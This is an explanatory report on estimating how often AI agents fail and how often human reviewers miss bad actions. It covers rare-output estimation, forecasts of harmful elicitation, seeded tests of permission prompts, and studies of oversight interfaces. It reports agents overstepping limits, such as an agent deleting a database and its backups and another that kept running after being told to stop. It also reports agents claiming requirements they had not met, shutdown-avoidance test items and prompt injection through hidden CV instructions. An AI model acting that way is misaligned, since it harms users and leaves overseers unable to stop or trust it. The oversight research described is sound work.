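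Somebody with no prior evidence might treat every failure rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After n clean trials, the probability that the next n are also clean is then (n + 1)/(2n + 1), which is about one half when n is large. On that assumption, after a month without a failure, the next month has a roughly even chance of also being free of failures if the workload stays the same.

### Estimating a rare output without waiting for it

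Counting failures takes so long that researchers have looked for ways to get more information from each run of a model. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied a small version of the problem. They gave tiny language models random text of a specified kind and estimated how often a model would produce one particular token (a word or word fragment) next. The tokens had probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Wu and Hilton obtained reference values from about 4.3 billion samples, then allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs of the model, too few for a simple count to work.

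Importance sampling deliberately makes a rare output more common in testing, then corrects the estimate to account for this. Suppose a certain kind of input triggers the output, and the tester samples such inputs 1,000 times as often as they normally occur. Each hit then counts as one thousandth of a hit, so ten hits in 10,000 samples would give an estimate of one in a million. The correction is exact, but the method fails if the tester can't find any inputs that trigger the output.

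The alternative, activation extrapolation, estimates the probability of a rare output without finding inputs that cause it. Wu and Hilton recorded the numbers that a model computes just before it chooses a token, and split each record into two uncorrelated parts. By combining parts from different runs, they turned 65,536 records into more than 4 billion artificial ones, some of which may produce the rare token. The method assumes that the two parts are independent, but uncorrelated parts can still depend on each other.

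Wu and Hilton scored each estimate q against the reference probability p with the Itakura–Saito loss, p/q − ln(p/q) − 1. The loss is zero for a correct estimate, 6.7 for one ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high. Importance sampling had the lowest loss, followed by recombination. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve barely beat guessing a constant.

Wu and Hilton ranked the methods after adjusting every method's estimates with a formula fitted to the reference probabilities, which a tester of a real system would not have. They did this because importance sampling often returned an estimate of exactly zero, for which the loss is infinite. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, replaced the loss with one that stays finite at zero and compared the methods again without the adjustment. They also added a method that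 reaches the rare event in stages. It starts with many sets of internal activations, keeps those closest to producing the target token, makes slightly varied copies of them and repeats. If one in ten sets passes each of eight stages, the estimate is one in 100 million.

Recombination tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens, and performed best when underestimates were penalized much more heavily than overestimates. When the penalties were about equal, the staged method did better in most comparisons, although its errors varied more from token to token. Across the methods compared, that variation was between 0.6 and 3.1 powers of ten, so an estimate for any single token could easily be off by a large factor. Parulekar and Liu do not regard their estimates as a safety certificate. They used the same models as Wu and Hilton, none with more than four layers, and nobody has shown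 that the results carry over to large models or to outputs longer than one token.

### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) takes a rougher approach that works on large models. A language model gives different answers when it is asked the same query many times, so every query has some probability of producing the bad behaviour, called its elicitation probability. The forecast uses differences in this probability that a test can miss. For example, two queries may both be refused in a test even though one would produce the behaviour once in 1,000 tries and the other once in a billion.

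The tester estimates the elicitation probability p of every query in the test and converts the ten highest into scores, −log(−log p). Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that under fairly general conditions these scores increase linearly with the logarithm of the number of queries. The tester fits a line to the scores and extends it to larger numbers of queries.

In an invented example, a test has 1,000 queries. The tenth-riskiest has an elicitation probability of 10^−8 and the riskiest 10^−6. The exponent shrinks by a quarter, from 8 to 6, as the queries become ten times rarer. If the pattern holds, the tester can predict, without having seen any failures, that the riskiest of 10,000 queries will have an exponent of 4.5 and the riskiest of 100,000 about 3.4, or one failure in roughly 2,400 tries.

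Jones, Tong and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 machine-written queries for each. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 powers of ten for a simpler statistical model. The forecasts were within a factor of ten 72% of the time. If the average error covers the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler model.

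Most of these tests measured the probability that the model would produce one fixed harmful sentence, because a tester can calculate that in a single pass through the model. A smaller test with Claude 3.5 Haiku sampled whole answers and checked them for a telltale word, and its forecasts were off by a factor of only about 1.5 on average. In the experiment closest to agents, the model answered multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown. Forecasts of how many system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to the model) would lead it to pick the bad option were off by a factor of about 11 on average. Jones, Tong and colleagues acknowledge that multiple-choice answers are weak evidence of what an agent would do with real tools.

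Sampling whole answers takes a lot of compute. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) use importance sampling to reduce it. They alter a model's internal activations to make it more willing to give harmful answers, sample from the altered model, and reweight each answer by how likely the original model was to give it. Their estimates matched those from brute-force sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. About 500 samples were enough to estimate a probability near one in 10,000. The method needs access to the model's weights, so an outside tester can't apply it to a commercial model unless the developer cooperates.

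Their results also show that a single run can miss many failures. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely answer to each of 313 harmful requests, 1.6% of the requests led to a harmful answer. When 10,000 answers were sampled per request, 74% of the requests led to at least one harmful answer. Small changes of wording also had large effects. Microsoft's Phi-4 had a probability of about one in a million of giving a harmful answer to one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, and 19% for a rewording with the same meaning. A tester who measures only one wording of each request, however precisely, may therefore learn little about how the model will respond to a user who words it differently.

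Angell and colleagues used estimates for 30% of their reworded queries to forecast the highest risk among the other 70%, and the forecasts were close. This test may be easier than it sounds, because they describe randomly splitting 25 rewordings of each of 309 requests, so nearly every request would have had rewordings in both groups. The forecasts would then have covered new wordings of requests already sampled, and the risk from entirely new requests might be harder to predict.

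### Weighting by use

All these forecasts assume that the queries in the test and in use come from the same distribution. When they don't, a tester who knows the operational profile can correct for it:

Rate in use = sum over all kinds of situation of (share of use × failure rate in that kind of situation)

A hypothetical company uses an agent for reports (90% of tasks), programming (9%) and database administration (1%). Testers run 300 trials of each type of task and see 0, 3 and 30 failures, respectively. The raw failure rate is 33 in 900, or 3.7%. Weighted by use, it is 0.09 × 1% + 0.01 × 10%, or 0.19%.

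Most of the uncertainty comes from the reports. After 300 trials without a failure, the failure rate on reports could still be as high as 1%, which would add 0.9 percentage points to the total, nearly five times the whole estimate. After 3,000 such trials, reports could add at most about 0.09 points. Testers who concentrate on dangerous tasks learn a lot about those tasks but may still leave the overall rate very uncertain.

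The company can get the share of each kind of situation from its logs, or from a trial period if the agent is new, but the shares will change as people give the agent more to do. Any kind of situation that nobody tested effectively enters the calculation with a failure rate of zero, as large inboxes did in Summer Yue's trial of OpenClaw.

### Why attackers have no operational profile

Scenarios can't be given fixed weights when an attacker adapts, because the attacker chooses the scenario after finding out where the agent is weak. Suppose an attack always works in one of 72 scenarios and never in the other 71. The average success rate is 1.4%, but an attacker who has found the weak scenario will use only that one and succeed every time. If the developer fixes it, the attacker moves to the next weakest. So although past office work roughly predicts the mix of future office work, past attacks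 don't predict the mix of future attacks.

The risk from such an attacker depends on the highest success rate in any scenario, and a record with no successful attacks bounds that rate much less tightly than it bounds the average. Ten runs of one scenario with no successful attacks are compatible with a success rate of up to 26%. The attacker can also write new attacks, as the red-teamers from CAISI and AISI did against Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

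Tail extrapolation does not solve this problem. It forecasts how risky the riskiest of many queries from a fixed source will be, and Jones, Tong and colleagues tested it only against adversaries who do not adapt. Testers can still report how often attackers succeed with a stated amount of time, skill and access. Anyone who relies on that figure has to judge how much effort real attackers will make, which no test of the agent can determine.

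## How do you measure the probability that a person fails to intervene?

Companies that use agents usually log every permission prompt and the user's answer. The miss rate can't be calculated from such a log, because nobody has marked which proposed actions were bad. When bad actions are rare, a perfect reviewer and a user who approves everything without reading it have almost the same approval rate.

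Let b be the share of prompts that propose a bad action, m the reviewer's miss rate and f the reviewer's false-block rate. Then:

Approval rate = (1 − b)(1 − f) + bm

Claude Code users approve 97% of prompts. If one action in 1,000 is bad, a reviewer who catches every bad action and refuses 2.9% of the harmless ones will have that approval rate, and so will a reviewer who misses every bad action and refuses 3.0% of the harmless ones. The approval rate is therefore compatible with any miss rate from 0 to 100%. Raftari (2026), in *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance*, warns that a high approval rate alone does not demonstrate informed oversight. A low rate doesn't either, since the reviewer may be refusing the wrong actions.

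Response times help a little in judging whether people read what they approve. Nobody can read a forty-line script in one second, but a person who takes a minute to approve it may have been reading something else.

Experts could go back through the log and label the bad actions, but these are so rare that it is much quicker to plant 100 and count how many the reviewers catch.

### Planting known bad actions

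Suppose a company wants to know how often its reviewers approve deletions that nobody asked for. Testers write requests based on past incidents, such as a request to delete other people's branches on a shared server. To estimate the last factor in the formula for executed bad actions, they should first run these requests through the permission classifier and keep only those it allows, because reviewers never see the rest. The planted requests need the same layout and style of explanation as real ones, or reviewers will learn to recognise the test.

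Approving a planted request must also be harmless, so the software discards the command instead of running it. The testers fix the frequency in advance, say one prompt in 100, and choose the positions at random. They record each answer and how long it took.

The test also needs harmless lookalikes, such as a request to delete a branch that the agent created an hour earlier. The share of lookalikes that reviewers refuse is an estimate of their false-block rate on that kind of action, though their rate on routine prompts will probably be lower.

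If reviewers approve 20 of 100 planted bad actions, the estimated miss rate is 20%, with a margin of about eight percentage points either way. The margin is wider if a few careless reviewers account for most of the misses, just as repeated runs of one scenario are less informative than runs of different ones. If one prompt in 100 is a planted bad action, a reviewer who answers 200 prompts a day would need 50 working days to see 100 of them. The company can therefore measure a team fairly quickly but needs months to rate one person.

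### Threat images and covert tests at airports

Airports have used fake threats to test their baggage screeners for more than twenty years. Threat image projection (TIP) adds a stored X-ray picture of a bomb, gun or knife to the image of a passenger's bag. A screener who suspects something presses a button, and the system immediately reports whether it had added a threat. If it had, the screener examines the bag again without the added picture, in case the picture was hiding a real threat.

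Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed about 1.2 million planted images that 728 screeners saw over four years at a European airport. The system planted a threat in 2.9% of bags. The screeners knew that it monitored them, but they didn't know which bags it would use. (Employers can't always keep even that much from staff.)

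Buser and colleagues first checked whether the scores separate good screeners from bad ones. They measured this by reliability, the share of the variance between screeners' scores that comes from real differences and not from luck. When the average hit rate was below 90%, about 100 images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for a first impression or for comparing groups. Decisions about individuals, such as sending someone for retraining, need at least 0.8, which took 214 images on average. As hit rates rose over the four years, the screeners' scores bunched together near the top, and the number of images needed for 0.7 roughly doubled. The data can't show whether the screeners became better at finding threats or came to recognise the pictures, of which the airport replaced at least 10% a year.

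Buser and colleagues tested whether the scores predict how well screeners detect real objects by comparing them with the results of about 1,200 covert tests, in which auditors tried to get prohibited items through in their bags. Screeners caught 79% of these items, a lower rate than for planted images. Screeners whose TIP scores were one standard deviation higher had nearly 50% higher odds of passing a covert test. So TIP can rank screeners, but it overstates how many real threats they would find. One reason may be that some planted images look artificial. In an earlier study that Buser and colleagues cite, screeners judged about a third of the planted images unrealistic.

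The covert rate also depends on how difficult the tests are. The airport graded its tests by difficulty, and the statistical model that Buser and colleagues fitted implies detection probabilities of about 82% for the easiest grade, 61% for the next and 35% for the hardest, with everything else at its baseline value. The airport could have raised or lowered its 79% substantially by choosing different tests. Any miss rate measured with planted agent actions will likewise depend on how subtle those actions are, so the company has to report their subtlety.

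Covert tests elsewhere have had far worse results. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites a miss rate as high as 95% for baggage screeners. That figure matches 2015 press reports that testers from the US Department of Homeland Security got banned items past checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. The department kept its detailed results classified, so there is no official rate to compare. "Baggage screeners" is also misleading, because the tests measured whole checkpoints, including pat-downs and metal detectors. In one reported test, staff failed to find a fake bomb taped to a tester's back. The testers also knew how the checkpoints worked.

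### Telling skill from caution

A reviewer can lower their miss rate by getting better at recognising bad actions or by refusing more actions. Signal detection theory separates the two. It assumes that every action gives the reviewer some impression of danger, and that the reviewer refuses any action whose impression exceeds a threshold. It also assumes that these impressions follow one bell curve for harmless actions and another of the same width for bad ones.

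The distance between the two curves, in standard deviations, measures how well the reviewer can tell bad actions from harmless ones:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of bad actions that the reviewer stops, so it equals one minus the miss rate. The false-alarm rate is the false-block rate. The function z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. The position of the threshold is the decision criterion:

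c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

A positive c means that the reviewer leans towards approving, and a negative c that they lean towards refusing. In an invented test, two reviewers see the same planted actions and lookalikes:

| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | 80% | 10% | 2.12 | 0.22 |
| Reviewer B | 95% | 30% | 2.17 | −0.56 |

B misses a quarter as many bad actions as A, mostly because it refuses more actions overall. The two are almost equally good at telling bad actions from harmless ones. Training A to spot dangerous commands would raise its d′, whereas telling it to be stricter would only move c, and A would then refuse about as many harmless actions as B does.

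A reviewer who catches all 20 planted actions has a hit rate of 100%, which has an infinite z-score. A common fix is to count half a miss, which makes the hit rate 97.5%.

Buser and colleagues could not calculate d′ because their system recorded only the total number of bags without a planted threat that screeners rejected. Many of those rejections were correct, since the bags contained oversized liquids or electronics that passengers should have taken out. Some TIP systems can solve this problem by also showing whole stored images of bags known to be harmless, which serve the same purpose as the lookalikes in a test of agent reviewers.

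### How rare threats change the reviewer

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) reported in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* that people become much worse at finding things such as knives in luggage when those things are rare. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that cutting the share of bags with a target from 50% to 1% in an artificial baggage-screening task raised the miss rate fourfold. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect, and it also affects radiologists and professional airport screeners.

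*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's criterion shifted strongly towards answering that no target was present, but their d′ did not change reliably. The average shift may be somewhat exaggerated, because small studies found the largest effects, but it would remain substantial after nearly any plausible correction.

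If reviewer A's d′ stays at 2.12 and c rises from 0.22 to 1.0, the miss rate rises from 20% to 48%. The false-alarm rate falls from 10% to 2%, so A's colleagues might think A had improved.

The shift can be rational. If one in 1,000 actions is bad and A wants to make as few mistakes in total as possible, the best c is about 3.3, and A would miss almost 99% of bad actions. A c of zero is justified only if missing a bad action is about 1,000 times as bad as refusing a harmless one. Many deletions probably do that much harm to the company, but the reviewer is annoyed by every interrupted task and may never hear about a miss.

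This complicates seeded tests. If one action in 1,000 is bad and testers plant ten more, reviewers see bad actions about 11 times as often as they normally would. They will probably be more suspicious during the test than after it.

*Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* describes a study in which researchers slipped 50 cases with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of a hospital breast-screening service over nine months, so that cancers stayed rare. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a single session, half of them with cancer, they missed 12%. The second session alone would have underestimated the miss rate in the clinic by more than half.

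In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of planted targets directly. Students looked for a letter T among Ls, and one display in ten contained a T. In one condition, the researchers scattered 50 extra displays with a T among the 250 ordinary ones and pointed out the T after each answer. Students then found more Ts in the ordinary displays. False alarms stayed very rare, and eye tracking in a later experiment suggested that students had become better at directing their eyes to likely targets. Becker and colleagues therefore attribute the gain to better searching rather than a lower threshold. This explanation fits poorly with the pattern in the meta-analysis. Either way, planting targets changes the performance the tester is trying to measure.

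The benefit also depended on what the researchers planted. When students searched for both T and O, planting mostly one letter helped them mainly with that letter. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a similar pattern in a game where players search luggage for 78 illegal items. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. If a company plants only deletions, its reviewers may therefore become good at catching deletions but still miss a change to access permissions.

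Some of these misses may be slips that people could correct. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) argues that people answer faster when targets are rare, and that the resulting misses are easy to reduce. If that holds for permission prompts, giving users a few seconds to take back an approval would help. Forcing people to wait before they answer has worked less well. In an experiment cited by Becker and colleagues, it did not eliminate the effect.

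Testers can limit the distortion by planting fewer bad actions and pooling results from many reviewers. At a rate of one in 500, collecting 100 results takes 50,000 prompts, which would be feasible for a large company but not a small one. Testers could also give different groups different rates, such as one in 20, one in 100 and one in 500, and see how the miss rate changes. Extending that trend to the real base rate would be risky because few studies have gone below 1%, and most of the rare-target conditions that Caruso and colleagues analysed had targets in 2% to 5% of displays.

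Test designers must also decide whether to give feedback. TIP tells screeners immediately whether they were right, which motivates and trains them. But Caruso and colleagues found that feedback after every answer increased the criterion shift, probably because it keeps reminding people how rare targets are. Reviewers of agents seldom get such feedback in ordinary use, so a test meant to estimate their usual miss rate should not provide it.

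### When the person is too slow

A reviewer who recognises every bad action can still fail if the agent is already carrying it out. The intervention works only if:

time to alert + time to decide + time to stop < time to harm

Raftari calls the failure to meet this condition intervention latency. He proposes comparing the shortest observed time to a harmful effect with the time it takes to raise an alert and stop the agent under a realistic workload. He uses the shortest time because an average can hide the dangerous cases. If an agent usually takes a minute to do damage but takes nine seconds in a fifth of cases, a person who needs 18 seconds to stop it will be too late in that fifth.

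The Cursor agent took roughly nine seconds to delete PocketOS's database and backups. Suppose the alert takes two seconds, the decision 15 and the stop command one, for a total of 18 seconds. Even if the company trained its staff to decide twice as fast, the total would still be 10.5 seconds. When several agents are running, alerts can also queue. If three arrive together and each decision takes 15 seconds, the third person's database is unprotected for 30 seconds before anyone looks at it.

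Testers should time the last step by stopping an agent and recording when its final command takes effect, not when somebody presses the button. Such a test on dummy emails could have shown Summer Yue that OpenClaw would keep running after she told it to stop.

The chance of being too late combines with the chance of missing the action:

P(person fails) = 1 − (1 − P(misses)) × (1 − P(too late, given that they noticed))

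If a person misses 20% of bad actions and is too late to stop 20% of those they notice, they fail to prevent 36%. A permission prompt prevents late responses, because the agent waits for the answer. Raftari argues for such a pause before any consequential action. But somebody has to answer all the prompts, and people miss the rare bad one when harmless prompts are frequent.

### Controllability trials with drivers

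Carmakers also have to estimate how often drivers will fail to intervene when the steering or brakes malfunction and they have a second or two to react. ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, rates each hazard by how severe the harm could be, how often drivers are in the situation, and how controllable it is. A hazard is "simply controllable" if at least 99% of drivers can avoid the harm, "normally controllable" if at least 90% can, and "difficult to control" if fewer than 90% can. A worse rating leads to stricter requirements for the system.

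A manufacturer can support a rating by running a trial in a simulator or on a test track. The testers choose a fault, such as a sudden pull on the steering wheel, and a pass criterion, such as staying in the lane. They recruit ordinary drivers, don't tell them what will happen, and trigger the fault during the drive.

The standard's guidance suggests 20 valid results per scenario. If all 20 drivers succeed, the trial supports a controllability of 85% with 95% confidence. If only 85% of drivers could control the fault, the chance that 20 random drivers would all succeed is 0.85^20, or about 4%, so the testers can reject 85% and anything lower. They can't rule out 90%, because all 20 would then succeed 12% of the time. Twenty successes therefore don't strictly demonstrate the 90% that defines "normally controllable", although they count as suitable evidence for that rating under the guidance.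 Demonstrating 90% at the same confidence would take 29 successes in a row, and 99% would take 299.

A single failure makes a large difference in such a small trial. With 19 successes out of 20, the testers can claim only that the success rate is at least about 78%.

Manufacturers can't easily get around this by testing each driver ten times, because the second fault would no longer be a surprise. Airport screeners can produce useful results for years even though they expect planted threats. A test of whether users can stop a runaway agent would have the same problem as the driver test, because after the first time users would probably be ready to stop it.

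### Estimates without a live test

Nuclear plants can't cause a meltdown to test their operators, so engineers estimate the probability of human error from tables, a practice called human reliability analysis. One widely used method is SPAR-H, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published as NUREG/CR-6883. It starts with an error probability of 0.01 for a diagnosis (working out what is wrong) and 0.001 for an action (such as pressing the right button). The analyst multiplies these by factors for eight conditions: available time, stress, complexity, experience and training, procedures, the design of displays and controls, fitness for duty, and work processes.

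Suppose a person has to work out from an alert that an agent is damaging a production system. They have barely enough time (a factor of 10), they are under high stress (2), and the display is poor (10). The other five conditions are normal, so their factors are 1. Multiplying gives 0.01 × 200 = 2, which can't be a probability. When three or more conditions are worse than normal, SPAR-H therefore uses a formula that stays below 1, where N is the starting probability and F is the product of the factors:

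Error probability = N × F / (N × (F − 1) + 1) = 2 / 2.99 ≈ 0.67

Pressing the stop button under high stress adds 0.001 × 2 = 0.002, so the total stays at about 0.67. If the company improved the display to a normal standard, only two bad conditions would remain and the diagnosis error probability would be 0.01 × 20 = 0.2. Under SPAR-H, a better display would prevent about 70% of the failures in this example.

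Chemical plants and refineries use a much simpler convention. In a layer of protection analysis, engineers list the safeguards against an accident and give each a probability of failing when it is needed. For an operator who responds to an alarm, that probability is usually 0.1. If a tank would overfill once in ten years without an operator, engineers estimate that it would overfill once in 100 years with one.

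The credit applies only if the alarm works independently of whatever caused the problem, the operator knows exactly what to do, and there is enough time to do it. Company rules often set that time at ten minutes or more. If the real probability of failure were 0.5, the tank would overfill once every 20 years.

Critics of these tables object to the origin of the numbers. SPAR-H's developers based many of the factors on a 1983 handbook for nuclear plants and filled the gaps with expert judgement. Multiplying the factors assumes that the conditions act separately, but lack of time causes stress, so an analyst who counts both may count one problem twice. Analysts can also disagree about the conditions. In the example, rating the display "poor" instead of normal raises the answer from 0.2 to 0.67, and the calculation can't determine which rating is right.

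Defenders reply that the alternative is often an unexplained guess. Boring and Blackman describe SPAR-H as reliable and easy to use, though they are from the Idaho National Laboratory, which developed it. An analyst can also use the tables to compare designs without trusting the exact probabilities. In the example, the display would be worth improving even if every number were wrong by a factor of two.

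The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission has also tried to give the estimates a better basis. Its newer method, IDHEAS-ECA, divides a human action into detecting the problem, understanding it, deciding, acting and coordinating with other teams. The method's documentation includes the human error data behind the probabilities, which addresses part of the complaint about where they come from. How to combine the effects of different conditions is harder to settle, and the commission paid the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory to evaluate the technical basis for the formula that IDHEAS-ECA uses.

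The tables are still not a good source for the miss rate on permission prompts. Their developers designed them for trained operators responding to alarms that usually indicate a real problem. A Claude Code user answers prompts that are nearly all harmless, and SPAR-H's eight conditions don't include the rarity of harmful ones. The alarm credit of 0.1 would be hard to justify for the same reason. A company that wants to claim this credit for its reviewers can test whether they qualify. The reviewers would have to catch 29 planted bad actions out of 29, by the same arithmetic as for the drivers.

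## What have experiments found about people's miss rates?

In August 2026 Anthropic published a test of permission prompts in which 1,053 people each saw one planted dangerous command, and 86% approved it. Four of five smaller experiments by other researchers produced lower miss rates, but none came close to the 10% that process engineers allow for an operator responding to an alarm.

### The test with 1,053 people

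A research vendor hired testers for a coding study. They worked in a purpose-built environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the vendor changed the text of one permission prompt to show a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving the prompt did no damage.

143 testers, or 13.6%, refused a dangerous command, with a 95% interval of about 12% to 16%. Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts.

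Anthropic does not give the size of the late group. Even if it had only 100 people, the interval around 5% would run from about 2% to 11%, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the decline. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late results come from different people, and Anthropic doesn't say whether the vendor chose the command's position at random. If people who click quickly also got through more prompts, they would be over-represented in the late group, and part of the decline would reflect differences between testers rather than fatigue.

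Planting a single command per person avoids a problem with most seeded tests, where people can become suspicious after spotting several fakes.

### From the testers to ordinary users

Anthropic concludes that auto mode is safer than the way a typical user handles permission prompts. That requires the testers to behave like typical users, but their situation differed in ways that push the miss rate in opposite directions. They had no code or data of their own to lose, and might reasonably have approved a deletion if they thought the test environment contained nothing valuable. But they also knew they were being evaluated, and the commands were clearly dangerous. Ordinary users might miss more, because many real bad actions look like routine work. The study can't show which effect is larger.

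Anthropic also doesn't report how many harmless prompts the testers refused. If they refused 3%, as Claude Code users do overall, their d′ would be about 0.8, meaning they could distinguish dangerous commands from harmless ones, but poorly. If they refused harmless prompts as often as dangerous ones (13.6%), they could not distinguish them at all. Anthropic doesn't list the commands or describe the testers' experience, and its article calls them professional testers in one place and developers in another.

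The company published the result to justify a change to its product. It has since announced that auto mode will also become the default in most Claude apps, although all the published data come from Claude Code. The count of 143 could be right despite this commercial interest, but outsiders can't check the choices behind it, such as how obvious the commands were.

Willison, commenting the day after the announcement, found the human result easy to believe. He wrote that confirmation fatigue is real and that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't lead to safe behaviour. He had doubts about the replacement, pointing out that the classifier had still missed 11% of the commands, and he wanted independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about prompt injection.

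Anthropic used an AI model to grade real user sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Among the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. So users sometimes let seriously harmful actions through even when their own data is at stake. But these figures are not miss rates, because Anthropic did not count the harmful actions that users refused. People who keep manual approval on may also give their agents different work from people who use auto mode.

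### What the usage figures add

A 97% approval rate is compatible with any miss rate, but Anthropic has published a second figure that helps interpret it. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, so they don't accept whatever it proposes. The difference between the two rates doesn't prove that users ignore permission prompts, because a plan offers much more to disagree with. A user might reject a plan because they prefer a different software library, which has nothing to do with danger.

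In 25% of interactive sessions, the prompts are off from the start, so nobody is asked to review the actions. If bad actions are spread evenly over sessions and people miss 86% of the ones they are asked about, the overall miss rate would be 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.86, or about 90%. Even with perfect reviewers, it would be 25%. The true share of unreviewed actions is probably higher than 25%, because many users switch off only some of the prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets certain shell commands run without asking. Many of these rules cover any Python or Node program, which in practice permits almost anything.

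Incident reports suggest that switching off prompts contributes to failures outside Claude Code too. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and attributes 105 of them partly to problems with user review. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt did not make clear what the command would do (a few reports involve both problems). For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains. These counts are not rates, but they suggest that reading prompts more attentively would have prevented only some of the failures.

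### Five smaller experiments

Other researchers have tested people who are not professional programmers, or reviewers who check finished work instead of commands.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) recruited 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an agent through a simulated day of emails, travel and purchases. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. In one group, people approved or refused each action.

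In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) gave 80 volunteers 12 decisions each, half of them about malicious actions. Some of these actions were harmful only because of earlier steps. In one scenario, the user wants an auditor to receive only summary totals. The agent asks to send the auditor report.csv, which looks fine unless the reviewer knows that the agent filled the file with raw invoice rows.

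In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed six Python tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code had a defect that the supplied checks did not catch. The researchers had warned participants that the checks covered only basic functionality.

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked 12 employees of a large technology firm to judge whether a web-browsing agent's answers were correct. Half of the answers were wrong.

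In *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), the largest of the five, 303 people worked with agents that an attacker had already compromised. One task was to choose a job candidate from CVs, one of which contained hidden instructions. Afterwards, the researchers asked participants whether anything had seemed unusual.

| Experiment | Share of items that were bad | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | One prompt per session | 86% |
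| Yan, approval of every action | 39% | 40% |
| Hossain and colleagues, ordinary prompt | 50% | 55% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues, hidden defects | 33% | 61% |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, standard interface | 50% | 46% |
| Li and colleagues, one-time warning | 100% | 91% noticed nothing |

The numbers are not directly comparable. Li and colleagues measured whether people reported noticing something, and counted "unsure" as noticing. Dissanayake and colleagues counted a defect as missed unless the participant fixed it, so somebody who spotted it but couldn't fix it would still count toward the 61%.

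Each rate also depends heavily on the items the researchers chose. In Yan's experiment, 88% of the people asked to approve every action let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, an unrequested call that few travellers would mind. Only 21% let it announce publicly that the user was travelling. Participants fixed 8% of the hidden defects on one programming task and 75% on another. Different actions or tasks could easily have moved either average by 20 points.

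All six tests used artificial settings, which is typical of the field. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) reports that oversight research is mostly conceptual work and controlled studies of artificial checking tasks, and that researchers have only begun to examine how people oversee AI in real use.

### Poor information

Of the possible causes of misses, poor information has some of the most direct evidence from agents, because Hossain and colleagues deliberately varied what reviewers could see. Each participant used one of four interfaces:

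| Interface | Malicious actions approved | Harmless actions refused | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 8.3% | 16 s |
| Plus the exact command details | 43.3% | 10.0% | 23 s |
| Plus the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 12.5% | 39 s |
| The same facts, organised around the action's overall effect | 24.2% | 14.2% | 33 s |

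In the auditor scenario, the last interface displays the user's restriction and states that the agent built the attachment from raw invoice rows.

People with more information became more cautious and refused more harmless actions. They also got better at telling violations from harmless actions, with a pooled d′ of about 1.3 for the short description and 1.8 for the last interface. Most of the improvement came from adding information. Organising it reduced misses by a further 8 percentage points, with an interval from a 20-point reduction to a 4-point increase. When the violation depended on a chain of several steps, organising the information made no difference, and people approved 7 of 30 such actions with either the log or the organised version.

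Someone who answers 100 prompts a day would spend about 28 minutes more with the last interface than with the short description, and the extra time might encourage them to switch the prompts off.

Giving reviewers more help doesn't always reduce misses. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed an interface that lists the requirements of a task and marks each one as met, unknown or contradicted. Accuracy rose from 72.9% with a standard interface to 77.1% with the new one, but the published averages imply that people accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either interface. The whole gain came from two correct answers that people rejected with the standard interface but accepted with the new one. When people accepted a wrong answer, they were more confident with the new interface (4.8 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.6).

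The source of the information may explain why the two experiments differ. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues wrote the checklist by hand from the agent's own account, so if the agent wrongly claimed to have met a requirement, the reviewer saw a green tick. Hossain and colleagues designed their interface to draw on a separate record of what the agent did, and in the experiment its statements were always correct. They acknowledge that a confident but wrong summary could mislead people, and propose testing that next.

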